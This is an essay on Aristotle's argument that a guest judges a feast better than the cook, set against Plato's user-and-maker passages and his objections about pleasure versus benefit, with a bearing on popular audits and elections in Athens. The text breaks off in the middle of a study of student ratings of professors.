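# Aristotle's user argument: judging results instead of judging experts

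## What did Aristotle argue about the guest and the cook?

The user argument is the claim that those who use or live with a product can judge it as well as, or better than, the expert who made it. The classic statement is from the Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC), who remarked that a guest judges a feast better than the cook does. He was asking whether ordinary citizens, with no training in government, should choose their officials and call them to account afterwards. An opponent of democracy can object that only someone who has mastered an art can tell good work from bad in it, so only people skilled in government can judge governors. Aristotle answered that in some arts, people who have not mastered the art can also judge the work.

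Aristotle knew a good deal about how Greek cities ran themselves. His school compiled accounts of 158 societies, Greek and non-Greek, and he spent most of his adult life in democratic Athens. But he lived there as a resident alien, and Lockwood points out in *In Praise of Solon* that the law gave him no part in the democracy he described.

### Solon's division of power

Aristotle spends much of Book III of the *Politics* on who should hold supreme authority in a city. Risse (2001), in *The Virtuous Group*, lists the grounds on which different groups claim it as freedom, wealth, education, good birth, military power and virtue, to which the multitude can add its numbers. In Chapter 11 (1281a39–1282b13 in the standard page and line numbering), Aristotle weighs the claim of the many against that of the few best citizens.

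Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, argues that the chapter contains two puzzles. The first is whether the many or the few best should have authority. The second, which begins at 1281b21, is what the mass of free citizens should have authority over, given that most of them are poor and have no special merit. The guest and the cook belong to this narrower puzzle. There Aristotle defends the people's right to choose and examine the men who govern, not government by the people.

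Aristotle's model is Solon, the lawgiver who reformed Athens early in the sixth century BC. Solon sorted the citizens into four classes by property. The lowest class, the day-labourers, could sit in the assembly and the law courts but could not hold office. According to Aristotle, the people as a body elected magistrates from the richer classes and audited them. This history may be less secure than the theory. Lockwood cites the historian Mogens Hansen, who observes that only Aristotle's *Politics* and the writer Isocrates credit Solon with giving the people these two powers.

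Aristotle arrives at this arrangement by considering two dangers. If poor men of no distinction hold the great offices alone, their folly will lead them into error and their dishonesty into crime. If the city excludes them from everything, it will fill with enemies. Electing and auditing officials lets them share in power without holding office alone. Elsewhere in the work, in passages that Lockwood translates, he calls this the minimum power that Solon could have given the people, since without it they would have been "enslaved and hostile". He also sees a benefit for government, since good men fill the offices and rule justly because others have the authority to inspect them.

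The argument about stability does not require the people to judge well, since a city might let them vote and audit officials merely to keep the peace. But their decisions affect how the city is governed, so it matters whether they judge competently. Aristotle therefore also needs an argument about their competence, and he introduces it by stating the case against his own view.

### The objection from expertise

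The objector begins with medicine, arguing that only someone who could have healed the patient, namely another doctor, can judge whether a doctor has done it properly. Doctors should therefore answer to doctors, and practitioners of every other art to their peers. The objector applies the same reasoning to elections, because choosing well also takes knowledge. People who know geometry will choose a geometer rightly, and people who know how to steer will choose a pilot rightly. The objector concedes that laymen have some ability to choose in some occupations, but denies that they can ever choose better than those who know. If governing resembles these arts, the many should neither elect magistrates nor audit them.

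The underlying assumption is that the ability to judge a piece of work comes from being able to do it, or at least from knowing how. Greek readers would have found this familiar. Cammack (2013) remarks in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy* that expertise has been a leading test of fitness to rule since at least Plato.

### Aristotle's replies

Aristotle gives his earliest reply while he is still laying out the objection. He observes that the word "physician" covers three sorts of people: the ordinary practitioner, the master of the art, and the educated person who has studied medicine without practising it. Every art has people who have studied it in this way, and we credit them with judgment as much as we credit the professionals. Judging an art therefore doesn't require practising it. Someone may know enough medicine to recognise a botched treatment and still be unfit to treat patients. But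 this reply does little for the democrat's case, because it still ties judgment to study. It counts the well educated as qualified critics but still excludes Solon's day-labourers.

Aristotle next returns to what he calls "our old answer", the collective argument. Provided the people are not utterly degraded, each of them may be a worse judge than the specialist, but together they judge as well or better. He explained at the start of the chapter that each ordinary person has some share of virtue and practical wisdom, and that when many of them meet they become something like one man with many feet, hands and senses. He does not think this is true of every multitude, because the same reasoning would then apply to animals, and some men, he adds, hardly differ from animals.

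Aristotle then makes the user argument in a single sentence. In some arts, he writes, the artists are neither the only nor the best judges of their products, because people who do not possess the art can recognise what it produces. The master of a house, who lives in it, judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

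Aristotle claims that the user can judge the result too, and, more boldly, that the user judges it better than the maker. The first claim is enough to answer an objector who wants to reserve judgment for the maker's peers. All three examples illustrate the bolder claim, but a defense of democracy requires only the first, at least if the aim is to show that popular audits are not absurd.

The users in these examples also differ in expertise. The pilot is an expert in steering, though not in carpentry, and a few lines earlier the objector had cited him as a specialist whom only the knowledgeable can choose. When a carpenter defers to a pilot, one craftsman defers to another, and an opponent of democracy could accept that. (Plato's user of flutes, the flute-player, is also an expert.) The householder has no craft, or at most the craft of running a household, but has had years to learn the house's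 faults. The guest has only eaten the dinner. The argument therefore depends on the guest if it is to reach citizens who have neither studied government nor practised a related craft.

Unlike the collective argument, the user argument does not depend on numbers, since a single guest can judge a dinner. This seems to conflict with Aristotle's remark, earlier in the chapter, that each member of the multitude judges imperfectly when left to himself. Aristotle does not reconcile the two ideas, but one can do so by supposing that living under a magistrate gives each citizen something to judge from, and that judging together may correct what each gets wrong. On that reading the two arguments support each other, although either could fail without the other failing.

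### Two feasts in one chapter

The example of the guest and the cook is easily confused with another feast in the same chapter. To illustrate the collective argument, Aristotle says that a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner paid for by one person. That example compares two dinners, and the many are the people who provide the food. The example of the guest and the cook compares two judges of the same dinner. Here the many are represented by the guest, who judges better than the cook because the dinner was for him.

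Scholars disagree about what kind of meal the shared feast was. In an influential 1995 essay, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron interpreted it as a potluck, with each dish standing for the knowledge a citizen brings to debate. One man knows the coast of Sicily, another knows the cost of an expedition, and together they decide wisely whether to invade. Cammack finds no evidence that the Greeks held potlucks. Aristotle's adjective for the meal means only "collectively provided", and the contrast he draws is about cost. Cammack suggests a festival dinner paid for by a panel of sponsors, much as Athenians paid for warships from 358 BC. On this view, the many contribute virtue (courage, justice, moderation and good sense), and a large group has more of it. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, agrees with those who think the Greeks clearly did have meals much like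 potlucks. The user argument doesn't depend on who is right, since the guest who judges the cook brings neither a dish nor money.

Aristotle's remark that the many judge music and poetry better than a single man does is harder to classify. He explains it by their number, saying that some take one part, others another, and all of them together the whole. (Translators usually write that each "understands" or "appreciates" a part, but Cammack notes that the Greek clause has no verb.) The remark therefore belongs with the collective argument. Spectators at a play are surely users of it in some sense, much like guests at a dinner, and Aristotle could have said that they judge well because poets write for them, but he did not.

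### The user argument step by step

Aristotle's sentence is too short to be a complete argument for popular elections and audits. To get from guests judging a meal to citizens judging a magistrate, one has to reason roughly as follows.

1. In some arts, people who do not possess the art can recognise its product.
2. In those arts the maker is not the only judge of the product, and the user may judge it better than the maker does.
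3. Governing is one of those arts.
4. The citizens are the users of what governing produces.
5. To elect or audit a magistrate is to judge him by what he produces.
6. Therefore citizens can judge magistrates at least as well as experts in government can, and their lack of expertise is no reason to deny them elections and audits.

Only the first two steps are in the text. Aristotle says "some arts" and never says that government is one of them. The context makes it clear that he wants the reader to think so, because otherwise the sentence would not answer the objection. But he gives no reason for grouping government with cooking and building instead of with medicine, the objector's own example. He also does not give the obvious reply about medicine, that the patient judges the treatment better than the doctor.

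Step 3 also assumes more than it seems to. A cook plainly produces the feast, but it takes some thought to say what a treasurer or a general produces. Suppose it is the safety and prosperity of the city. Citizens must then be able to see whether the city is safe and prosperous, tell how much of this is the magistrate's doing, and agree well enough on what they wanted from him. They must also still be able to act once they know. A dinner guest meets these conditions easily, because he tastes the dish, knows who cooked it, wants roughly what the other guests want, and can decline the next invitation.

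Step 5 fits audits better than elections. An audit comes after a term of office, when there are results to judge, but voters in an election are like guests choosing a cook before the meal. They could still go by past results if the same men stood again for the same posts. But in Book VI, in Lockwood's translation, Aristotle lists a rule that nobody hold an office more than once, except generalships, among the typical features of democracies. In a city with this rule, voters would seldom have seen a candidate's work in the post they were filling. They would have to infer how he would do from his conduct elsewhere or his reputation, which is closer to what the objector had in mind when he said that choosing a pilot takes knowledge of steering.

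### Judging the dinner and judging the cooking

Modern writers distinguish two ways of holding an agent to account. Outcome-based accountability means rewarding, removing or punishing the agent based on the results of its actions. Process-based accountability means doing so based on how it decided or acted. The user argument supports the outcome-based kind, because a guest can tell that the fish is bad without entering the kitchen, and probably wouldn't know what to look for there.

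The physician objection gets much of its force from the difference between how well a doctor treats a patient and how the patient fares. Patients sometimes die under good treatment and recover under bad, so a doctor whose patient has died may deserve praise, and it takes another doctor to recognize this. Aristotle's reply does not address this point. It shows at most that users can judge products, and leaves open whether a product's quality is a fair measure of its maker.

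Athenian courts judged more than results. In the audit, or *euthyna*, they reviewed an official's acts as well as his financial accounts, as Lockwood describes it. A guest who has enjoyed a splendid dinner cannot tell from the meal whether the cook pocketed part of the money for it. Somebody must check the accounts and compare what the cook did with what he was supposed to do. Aristotle closes the chapter by saying that good laws should be supreme, and that magistrates should decide only those matters that laws cannot cover precisely. This suggests a division that he does not draw himself. Jurors can compare an official's conduct with the law where it specifies what he must do, but they have more need to look at results where it leaves him discretion.

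### Judging what one could not devise

The idea that people can judge what they could not have proposed themselves is older than Aristotle. The earlier Athenian historian Thucydides has the statesman Pericles say that the Athenians either judge public affairs or at least think them through rightly (2.40). In a well-known English translation, Pericles says that few can originate a policy but all can judge one, which is sharper than the Greek. Thucydides gives a clearer statement of the idea to Athenagoras, a democratic leader in the Sicilian city of Syracuse, who maintains that the rich are the best guardians of money, the intelligent the best advisers, and the many the best judges once they have listened (6.39).

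Cammack cites both passages as signs that Greek writers commonly had a low opinion of the multitude's intellect. The passages can support that reading and still favour democracy, since both speakers ask ordinary citizens to judge advice, not to produce it. Neither speaker argues that citizens judge well because they will live with the consequences. Athenagoras has the people judge after hearing the speeches, while Aristotle's guest judges after eating. The guest's task is easier in one respect, because he is judging the meal itself and not a forecast of it, but his verdict comes too late to change that meal.

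### How much weight have scholars put on it?

Scholars have put less weight on the guest and the cook than on the shared feast. As Hatzistavrou notes, most of the scholarly analysis concerns the part of the chapter that ends at 1281b21, which is also where political philosophers look for Aristotle's support for democracy. Aristotle gave this focus some encouragement. After saying that the guest judges better than the cook, he turns to a related worry, that inferior people should not have authority over greater matters than good people have, and he answers it by returning to the argument from numbers. The court, the council and the assembly hold the power, and each juror, councillor or assembly member is only a part of the whole body.

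When Aristotle recommends Solon's arrangement for magistrates, he compares the people to impure food, which can make a meal more wholesome when a cook mixes it with pure food. Hatzistavrou, citing Christopher Bobonich (2015), argues that this comparison contradicts the collective argument at the opening of the chapter. Aristotle says there that the many can surpass the few best by themselves, but the comparison implies that their judgment benefits the city only when combined with that of better men. If Bobonich is right, the user argument matters more than its one sentence would suggest, because it requires only that the many be governed, not that they surpass the few in virtue or wisdom.

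Other scholars have asked how collective judgment works. Cammack ties the chapter to the three tasks Aristotle mentions (elections, audits and trials) and points out that, so far as we know, voters did not make speeches to each other before voting in any of them. Aristotle also worries that his argument would apply to animals, which cannot speak, so debate can hardly be what makes the many wise. Melissa Lane (2013) likewise thinks the chapter describes adding up diverse contributions, not discussion. In a later essay, which Lockwood quotes, Lane holds that Aristotle thought the people could safely have authority over the chief magistrates by electing and inspecting them. On both readings, the collective argument applies to the same institutions as the user argument.

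*Democracy's Wisdom* (Ober, 2013) offers a rival account that gives experts a larger role. It draws from Aristotle and Athenian law-making a model in which voters weigh the reputations and arguments of experts in several fields before voting. These voters meet the physician objection by consulting physicians. This is a good answer, but it differs from the user argument because it relies on what experts tell voters rather than on the voters' own experience.

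The chapter still leaves room for expertise, since the guest judges the meal but leaves the cooking to the cook. Roussin (2022), in *Démocratie, expertise et délibération*, a discussion of a book on Aristotle by Jean-Marc Narbonne, cites a passage from Book VII in which Aristotle allows that if some men were as clearly superior to the rest as gods and heroes are to humans, it would be better for them to rule permanently. Roussin infers that Aristotle doubts anyone can identify such people beyond dispute. On this reading, generals and some other officers still need technical skill, and the people should elect the most skilled candidates.

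According to Roussin, Melissa Schwartzberg's 2016 article finds in Aristotle the view that citizens are equal in their capacity for political judgment, and her earlier review already recommends this equality as a safer basis for democracy than citizens' collective wisdom. If that is right, citizens' right to vote does not depend on their judging better than the experts, and the user argument supports a right they would have without it.

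Aristotle may not have been speaking for himself. Schwartzberg raises the possibility that he was testing other people's opinions, as he often did, and Risse thinks the opening lines make it doubtful that the collective argument is his own. Aristotle's wording is guarded. He says that the objections are "possibly" met, "to a great extent", and that the practice of democracies "may be really defensible". This caution matters more to the question of how democratic he was than to the user argument, which anyone can adopt if they are prepared to argue for step 3.

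## What does Plato say the user knows and the maker only believes?

Before Aristotle, his teacher Plato argued in the *Republic* (1930 translation) that users judge a product better than its maker. In his example, a flute-player knows which flutes are good, while the flute-maker merely believes what the player tells him. Plato was attacking poets, not defending ordinary people's judgment, and the users he mentions have all mastered an art. Whether his idea also supports the judgment of a dinner guest or a citizen depends on what he thought users know and how they come to know it.

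### The player, the maker and the painter

In Book X (601c–602b), Socrates, who leads the discussion, wants to show that poets can write impressively about generalship or cobbling without understanding either. He compares them to a painter who paints reins and a bit. A cobbler and a smith make the real ones. Socrates says that only the horseman knows what reins and a bit should be like, because he understands how to use them, and that the painter, the cobbler and the smith do not. Socrates adds that the same holds for everything, and that there are three arts for each thing: using it, making it and imitating it.

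Socrates reasons that the excellence, beauty and rightness of any tool, living creature or action depend entirely on the use for which somebody made it or nature suited it. A good flute is therefore one that serves a player well, and the player is the one who finds out whether it does. He concludes that the user has the most experience of the thing and tells the maker how well or badly it works.

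In Plato's example, the flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes respond properly and orders the kind he wants, and the maker obeys. Plato says the player has knowledge, while the maker has only right belief, which he gets from keeping company with someone who knows and "being compelled to listen to him". The painter has neither, since he doesn't play the flute or take instructions from anyone who does. He will paint whatever looks beautiful to "the ignorant multitude".

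Right belief in this sense is true, and it is enough for making good flutes. If the player asks for a hole a little higher up and the maker drills it there, the flute improves. The player can check this by playing, but the maker believes the hole belongs there only because he trusts the player, so if the player had been wrong, the maker would have been wrong too. Plato illustrates a similar gap in another dialogue, the *Theaetetus*, with an Athenian jury. The jurors may reach the right verdict about a crime without knowing what happened, because they have only heard speeches about something that an eyewitness saw. A defender of popular audits might find this comparison helpful, because jurors who had lived under the magistrate would also be witnesses, at least to the part of his work that had affected them.

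Plato moves quickly from the claim that a thing's goodness lies in its use to the claim that its user knows most about it. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge thought the opposite was generally true. Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, quotes Coleridge's remark that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. Coleridge is surely right about grooms, and a rider may ride for years without learning why horses go lame. Plato can reply that the rider still knows better whether this horse carries him well. The rider knows less than the groom overall, but he knows what matters for deciding whether the horse is good to ride.

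Plato's own examples differ in a related way. In *How to play the Platonic flute*, Fendt notices that the horseman only tells the makers what is good or bad about the bit, whereas the flute-player prescribes how to make the flute. Reporting takes less knowledge than prescribing, since a player can tell that a flute sounds thin without knowing how to fix it. Someone who audits an official has to say whether the work was good, but not how to do it better, so the horseman's kind of knowledge might be enough.

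### Does the flute-player know a Form?

Plato's use of the word "knowledge" here has puzzled scholars, because elsewhere he seems to reserve it for Forms. A Form is a single, unchanging, immaterial thing, such as beauty itself, and the many beautiful things we see are only likenesses of it. On the traditional reading of Book V of the *Republic*, to know is to grasp a Form, and we have only belief about visible things. The flute-player gets his knowledge by blowing into flutes, which does not seem like grasping a Form.

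The puzzle gets worse when the flute-player passage is compared with one a few pages earlier in Book X, where Plato describes three beds. A god makes the Form of the bed, a carpenter looks to that Form and makes a wooden bed, and a painter copies the way the wooden bed looks. The carpenter has some contact with the Form, but in the flute passage the maker has only right belief, the user has the top place, and Plato does not mention Forms.

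Moss (2007), in *What Is Imitative Poetry and Why Is It Bad?*, agrees that the two passages do not fit together easily, since a carpenter who looks to the Form of the bed should have more than correct belief about beds. She suggests that Plato has changed the subject from what a thing is to what makes it good. On her account, the user is the true expert because only he knows the thing's value, and if a Form is involved, it may be the Form of beauty or excellence rather than the Form of the flute. This explains why the passage belongs in an attack on painters. A lathe's function can't be seen, so its real quality can't be either, and a painter who wants ignorant viewers to admire a lathe need only make it big or shiny.

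Fendt thinks that scholars, Moss among them, have been too quick to merge the example of the flute with that of the bed. In the bed example, the one who knows is a god. In the bit and flute examples, the user, maker and imitator are all human, and the standard for a good bridle seems to be what the horseman has learned by riding with one, perhaps through trial and error with the cobbler. Fendt also points out that the flute-player is a musician, and so is one of the imitative artists Plato is supposed to be ranking lowest. Francisco Gonzalez, whom Fendt cites, takes a position between these two, holding that a thing's form shows in its use, so we learn what a flute should be by playing one, not by making one.

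Janaway, in *Plato on Knowledge*, reports that some scholars deny that Plato restricts knowledge to Forms. On their reading, he claims only that someone who knows no Forms cannot know anything else. A philosopher who knows what justice is could then also know that a particular city is just. A flute-player could likewise know that a particular flute is good, but only if he had first grasped some Form, and Plato never says that he has.

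Fendt and Gonzalez seem closer to the text, since Plato says that the user knows "by experience" and mentions no other source. He may be using "knowledge" loosely, because all he needs at this point is someone who knows more than a painter. This matters for the user argument because if the user must grasp a Form, only philosophers can really judge flutes or governments. If practice is enough, anyone with practice can judge, and the question becomes what counts as practice.

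### Weavers, pilots and guests

Plato gives more examples in the *Cratylus* (1926 translation), a dialogue about whether names belong to things by nature. Socrates asks how a carpenter makes a shuttle, the tool that carries thread across a loom. If the shuttle breaks while he is making it, he looks again to the form of a shuttle, which is something suited by nature to weaving, rather than copying the broken one. Here, unlike in the flute passage, the maker looks to a form. But when Socrates asks who is likely to know whether a given piece of wood has the proper form, Hermogenes answers that it is probably the weaver who will use it. Likewise, the lyre-player can best supervise the making of a lyre and judge it when it is finished, and the navigator can best judge the shipbuilder's work.

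Socrates then turns to names, which he treats as tools made by a lawgiver. The lawgiver also needs a user to judge his work, and Socrates says this user is the dialectician, a person who knows how to ask and answer questions.

This last case tells us most about Plato's idea of a user, because everybody uses names. If use alone qualified a person to judge, any speaker of Greek could judge the lawgiver's work, but Plato does not consider ordinary speakers. Socrates says earlier in the *Cratylus* that the weaver will use the shuttle well, and that "well" means "like a weaver". Arieti, in *Interpreting Plato*, accordingly reads this part of the dialogue as asserting the authority of the skilled, with the dialectician as the only judge of the lawgiver. An opponent of democracy could accept all of this and need only add that the skilled user of a city's laws and officials is a statesman.

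Plato leaves room, perhaps unintentionally, for untrained people to have the user's knowledge. He says in the *Republic* that the arts of using, making and imitating exist for everything, which must include the beds he has just been discussing. Presumably anyone who sleeps in a bed has mastered the art of using one. But Plato switches from beds to bits and flutes just when he introduces the user. If he had kept to beds, the person with knowledge would have been someone with no training at all.

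Of Aristotle's three judges in III.11, only the pilot clearly belongs with Plato's users. Plato himself uses the case in the *Cratylus*, where the carpenter makes a good rudder only if a steersman supervises him. The householder may also be skilled in using things, since Aristotle says elsewhere in Book III that the master of a household need not know how to do its work, only how to make use of it. But he could have that skill and know nothing about roofs except that his own leaks. The guest needs no skill at all, so Aristotle goes beyond what Plato's examples support by including him.

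A citizen who had sat on juries and held minor offices might have something like the pilot's expertise. Aristotle thinks people learn to rule by being ruled, just as a man should serve as a trooper before he commands cavalry. A trooper who has been through several campaigns can recognise a bad order. But Aristotle is describing how to train commanders, and Solon's day-labourers were never going to become commanders. He also says a man who lives by manual labour cannot practise the pursuits that show goodness. Yet the citizens whose competence he has to defend in III.11 are, by his own account, neither rich nor distinguished.

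Such citizens are probably most like the householder. They have lived under the city's government for years, so they know it far better than a guest knows his dinner, but they have never learned an art of using governments. Plato's principle therefore does not cover them as it stands. Aristotle must also claim that long acquaintance can partly substitute for skill. The example of the house makes this believable, since people who live in a house find out which rooms are cold.

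### When the ruler is the user

Aristotle discusses users and makers in two other places, neither of which helps the democrat much. In Book II of the *Physics* (194a33–b8), he says that two arts govern a material with knowledge, the art that uses the product and the art that directs its production. The helmsman knows what form a helm should have and prescribes it, while the maker knows which wood to use and what to do to it.

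This passage is fairer to makers than the *Republic* is, because the user and the maker each know something the other may not. It also gives Aristotle a good answer to the claim in III.11 that only someone who can produce a result can judge it, since a person can know what form a helm should take without knowing how to work wood. But the user here is again an expert who gives the maker orders.

Dos Santos, in *Aristote et le dualisme de la fin dans Physique II*, reads the passage as saying that a natural process has two aims, a completed form and the use of the thing in some function. Aristotle says that we too are in a sense an end, because we use everything as though it existed for our sake. He adds that "that for the sake of which" has two senses, which he explains in other works as the goal of an activity and the person who benefits from it. The guest is an end of cookery in the second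 sense, but benefiting from a meal doesn't mean he knows what the cook should aim at, just as a baby can't judge a cradle because it was built for her.

The more awkward passage comes in *Politics* III.4 (1277b25–30), a few pages before the guest and the cook. Aristotle asks there whether a good citizen has the same virtues as a good man. He says that rulers and subjects share most virtues, but that practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what to do, belongs only to the ruler. The subject needs only right opinion. Aristotle then borrows Plato's comparison, likening the subject to a flute maker and the ruler to the player who uses the flutes.

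The democratic reading of III.11 has to reverse these roles, treating magistrates as makers and citizens as the users who can tell whether the work is good. In III.4 the ruler knows and the subject listens. A critic could say that, by Aristotle's own comparison, citizens have no more right to audit magistrates than flute-makers have to examine musicians.

How damaging this is depends partly on who the "subject" is. Richard Kraut thinks the rulers and the citizens of Aristotle's best city are separate groups. On his reading, good men hold the highest offices for life, while citizens, who have only true opinion, hold minor ones. L. K. Gustin Law, in *Is Human Virtue a Civic Virtue?*, objects that Aristotle contrasts the ruler with the subject, not with the citizen. Among free men, ruler and subject are roles that the same person can fill at different times.

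Aristotle's definition of citizenship supports Law on this point. He says that jurors and members of the assembly hold a kind of office without a time limit, and that it would be absurd not to call them officials, since nobody in the city has more power. So a citizen who judges a magistrate is a ruler for that day, and the magistrate answers to him. The comparison with flutes would then support audits.

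This may well be a sound defence of popular juries, but it differs from the user argument. Law also thinks that jurors and assembly members can manage with true opinion because they decide as part of a large body. That may be enough for a fair verdict, but Plato attributes true opinion to the maker and knowledge to the user. The defence also has the citizen judge because he holds an office, whether or not he has lived with the magistrate's work.

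### What do citizens use?

A better way to deal with III.4 is to ask what the product is. Aristotle compares the subject to a flute-maker and the ruler to a flute-player, but he does not say what corresponds to the flute. Perhaps he means the work and obedience that subjects supply. In III.11 the product must be something that officials supply and citizens use. It could be the laws, the officials themselves, or the conditions of life that their decisions create.

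The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* explains that Aristotle often compares the politician to a craftsman who "produces, operates, and maintains a legal system". The comparison is imprecise, the entry adds, because lawmaking is, strictly speaking, a form of practical wisdom. Citizens use laws when they marry, trade or go to court, and a man who had spent twenty years on juries might be about as skilled a user of them as Plato could ask for. This experience would qualify him to judge lawgivers, but Solon's people audited magistrates, who mostly worked under laws others had made. The politician the encyclopedia describes also operates the system he produces, so he is a user too, and a more practised one than most citizens.

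Citizens might instead use officials, as a pilot uses a rudder. The assembly decides to send a fleet, the general takes it out, and the people judge him by how well he has served their purpose. This is the closest match to Plato's flute-player, who gives orders and expects obedience. But this works only if the people are already in charge, which the opponent of democracy denies. It is also demanding, because to use a general well, the people must know what to tell him to do, and Aristotle would call that practical wisdom.

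This leaves the conditions of life, such as safe roads, affordable grain and peace. A citizen needs neither authority nor an art to count as a user of these, because he lives in them whether he likes it or not. Aristotle gives some support for treating them as the purpose of ruling. Later in Book III he says that ruling over free people, like medicine and athletic training, aims at the good of those under it, and that the ruler benefits only incidentally, as a ship's pilot does because he too is on board.

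On this version, the comparison in III.4 is no longer a contradiction, because the same person can be the user of one thing and the maker of another, as Fendt observes about the *Republic*. A ruler may know how to use what his subjects produce, and they may still use what he produces, as diners eat what a cook has made.

The democratic reading therefore still holds, but in a weaker form than Plato's flute-player would suggest. Citizens who use only the conditions of life can report that grain is expensive or the roads are dangerous, but they cannot prescribe a remedy the way the flute-player tells the maker what to make. Their reports also describe the state of the city, whereas an audit requires a verdict on an individual official. Plato would probably not accept even their reports, because his discussion of the flute treats the multitude as viewers rather than users. They look at the painter's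 picture and admire whatever seems beautiful to them.

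## Can people judge what benefits them, or only what pleases them?

Plato raises two objections, in different dialogues, to letting diners judge a meal. The first is that diners judge food by how it tastes and not by whether it is good for them. The second is that the cook is the better judge even of the taste until the diners have eaten. The first objection weakens the user argument more, because only it applies to diners' judgments after the meal.

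### The doctor before a jury of children

In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Socrates distinguishes being in good condition from seeming to be. Many people seem healthy, he says, when only a doctor or an athletic trainer could tell that they are not. He then compares the arts that look after the body with those that look after the soul, matching medicine with justice and gymnastics with legislation. All four aim at what is best, but each has an imitation that aims at pleasure. A cook, for instance, poses as a doctor by claiming to know which foods are best for the body. Socrates says that "the doctor would starve to death" if the two had to compete before boys, or before men as foolish as boys, over which of them understood good and bad food.

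Near the end of the dialogue (521e–522a), Plato turns this contest into a trial. Socrates expects that if anyone prosecuted him, he would be like a doctor accused by a cook before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor has cut, burned and starved them and made them drink bitter medicine, while the cook has always given them plenty of nice things to eat. If the doctor truthfully answers that he did it all for their health, they will shout him down. Plato wrote this after an Athenian jury had condemned the real Socrates to death, so his readers knew he was alluding to that jury.

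The children are right that the medicine was bitter, but they wrongly judge whether it did them good by how it felt. Since the trial takes place after the treatment, Plato's objection applies to audits as much as to elections. A magistrate who raised taxes to repair the city walls might fail his audit because an accuser had paid for better festivals.

Aristotle's guest escapes this difficulty because people give feasts largely for their guests to enjoy, so a guest who says he enjoyed the dinner has judged most of what matters about it. He is no better placed than the children to judge whether the dinner was good for his heart. The householder can judge a benefit, since he can see for himself whether his house is dry. Citizens can observe some of the benefits of government in the same way, but others are more like the benefits of medicine, which are harder for the patient to judge.

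Plato also makes his case easier by choosing children as the judges. Adults take bitter medicine willingly because they remember being ill and recovering, and a patient who waits can often tell that a treatment worked. The children in the story give their verdict while they can still taste the medicine. But waiting won't help the people Socrates mentioned at the start, who feel well but aren't, and some services, which economists call credence goods, are hard to judge even after long use.

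### What the guest cannot tell before dinner

Plato's other objection is part of an argument against Protagoras, a professional teacher who held that man is the measure of all things. On his view, if a wine tastes sweet to someone, it is sweet for that person, and nobody can correct him. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), at 178a–179b, Socrates asks whether this is also true of the future. If a layman thinks he is about to have a fever and a doctor thinks he isn't, they can't both turn out to be right. A farmer can predict better than a lyre-player how sweet a wine will be. A musician knows better than a gymnastics teacher what will sound in tune, even to the gymnastics teacher. While a banquet is being prepared, the cook can judge better than a guest untrained in cooking how much pleasure it will give.

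Socrates says that he is not, for the moment, disputing what is or has been pleasant to each person. His real interest is lawmaking, which he brings up before and after these examples. Cities make laws because they expect to benefit from them later, and often they don't.

Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, calls this the "future argument" and reads it as exposing a contradiction in Protagoras's beliefs. Protagoras charged large fees for his wisdom, which he described as the ability to change how things seem to other people for the better. In Keeling's example, a drinker expects a wine to taste dry, while an expert winemaker predicts that it will taste sweet to him. If it tastes sweet, the drinker was wrong about his own future experience. If it tastes dry, the winemaker has shown no expertise. She might change his mind before he drinks, but his original prediction would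 still have been false. Protagoras must therefore give up either his experts or his claim that everyone is right about what they will experience.

Keeling shows that the argument doesn't need an objective standard of what is good for the drinker. Even if the drinker decides for himself whether the sweeter taste is an improvement, the winemaker must still predict his experience better than he can. This helps the user argument more than Plato may have intended. If a cook's skill includes predicting what guests will enjoy, we can test for it by asking them after dinner. Socrates' concession about past pleasure is provisional, since he later attacks the idea that perception is knowledge, but the banquet example would make little sense if guests couldn't tell whether they had enjoyed the food.

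The concession still covers less than a democrat needs. Socrates lets the guest judge past pleasure because the guest feels it. But as Keeling points out, Socrates by this stage treats a city's advantage as an objective fact that the city can be mistaken about. Nothing in the passage implies that citizens stop being mistaken once they have lived under a law for a while, so the objection from the *Gorgias* is still unanswered.

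On the other hand, comparing lawmaking to cooking assumes that somebody knows laws as cooks know dinners. Socrates shows that cities often misjudge the future, but not that anyone judges it better. Expertise in one field doesn't guarantee expertise in another, and Keeling remarks that a cook's opinions about politics are no more likely to be correct than anyone else's. Keeling adds that Protagoras could have escaped the argument by admitting that everyone is equally wise, although he would then have had no reason to charge for his wisdom. A democrat can more easily make that admission about politics. But it is hard to believe that everyone is equally wise on every subject, because someone who has built bridges will predict better than most citizens whether a new one will stand, and many public decisions are at least partly of that kind.

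### Audits, elections and laws

Aristotle's objector has a fair case about elections but a poor one about audits. The user argument already suits an audit better than an election, because an audit comes after the results, and the future argument widens the gap. The user argument is weakest for choosing new laws, since nobody has lived under them yet, and not much stronger for electing a newcomer.

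A defender of elections can reply that re-election is partly a judgment of past results. When an official stands again, voters have already experienced his work, as a guest has already eaten the cook's food. They don't have to predict each decision he will make, only decide whether to keep him, and his years in office give them good evidence for that. Political scientists call this retrospective voting, and it uses the kind of judgment that Socrates left to the guest. The same reply works for old laws that come up for repeal, because citizens have lived under them.

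This justifies only part of what elections do. Voters choose between candidates but may have experience of only one of them. A diner can't learn from one cook's bad dinner how well another cooks. Conditions also change, so a general who defended the city well may be the wrong man to besiege another. And voters must use the same vote to punish or reward the last term and to pick the best person for the next. These aims can conflict, for instance when an official has done badly but learned from it and is now the most capable candidate.

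An audit avoids these problems because it requires people to judge only the past. But it is worth having only if they judge whether the city benefited, and judging the past does not ensure this, since Plato's children were also judging the past.

### Students and their professors

Whether people's judgments follow benefit or pleasure is partly an empirical question. Testing it requires a service that people rate soon after using it, a separate measure of whether it did them good, and some assurance that the people who got the better service did not already differ from the rest. A few universities come close to meeting these conditions.

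Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses. All sections of a course have the same syllabus and exams. The mathematics professors mark the exams together, each marking one question for every student, so a lenient professor can't do much to raise the marks of his own class. Students with a bad calculus teacher must still take the later courses that build on calculus. Carrell and West could therefore estimate separately how much each professor improved students' results in introductory calculus and in the later mathematics, science and engineering courses.

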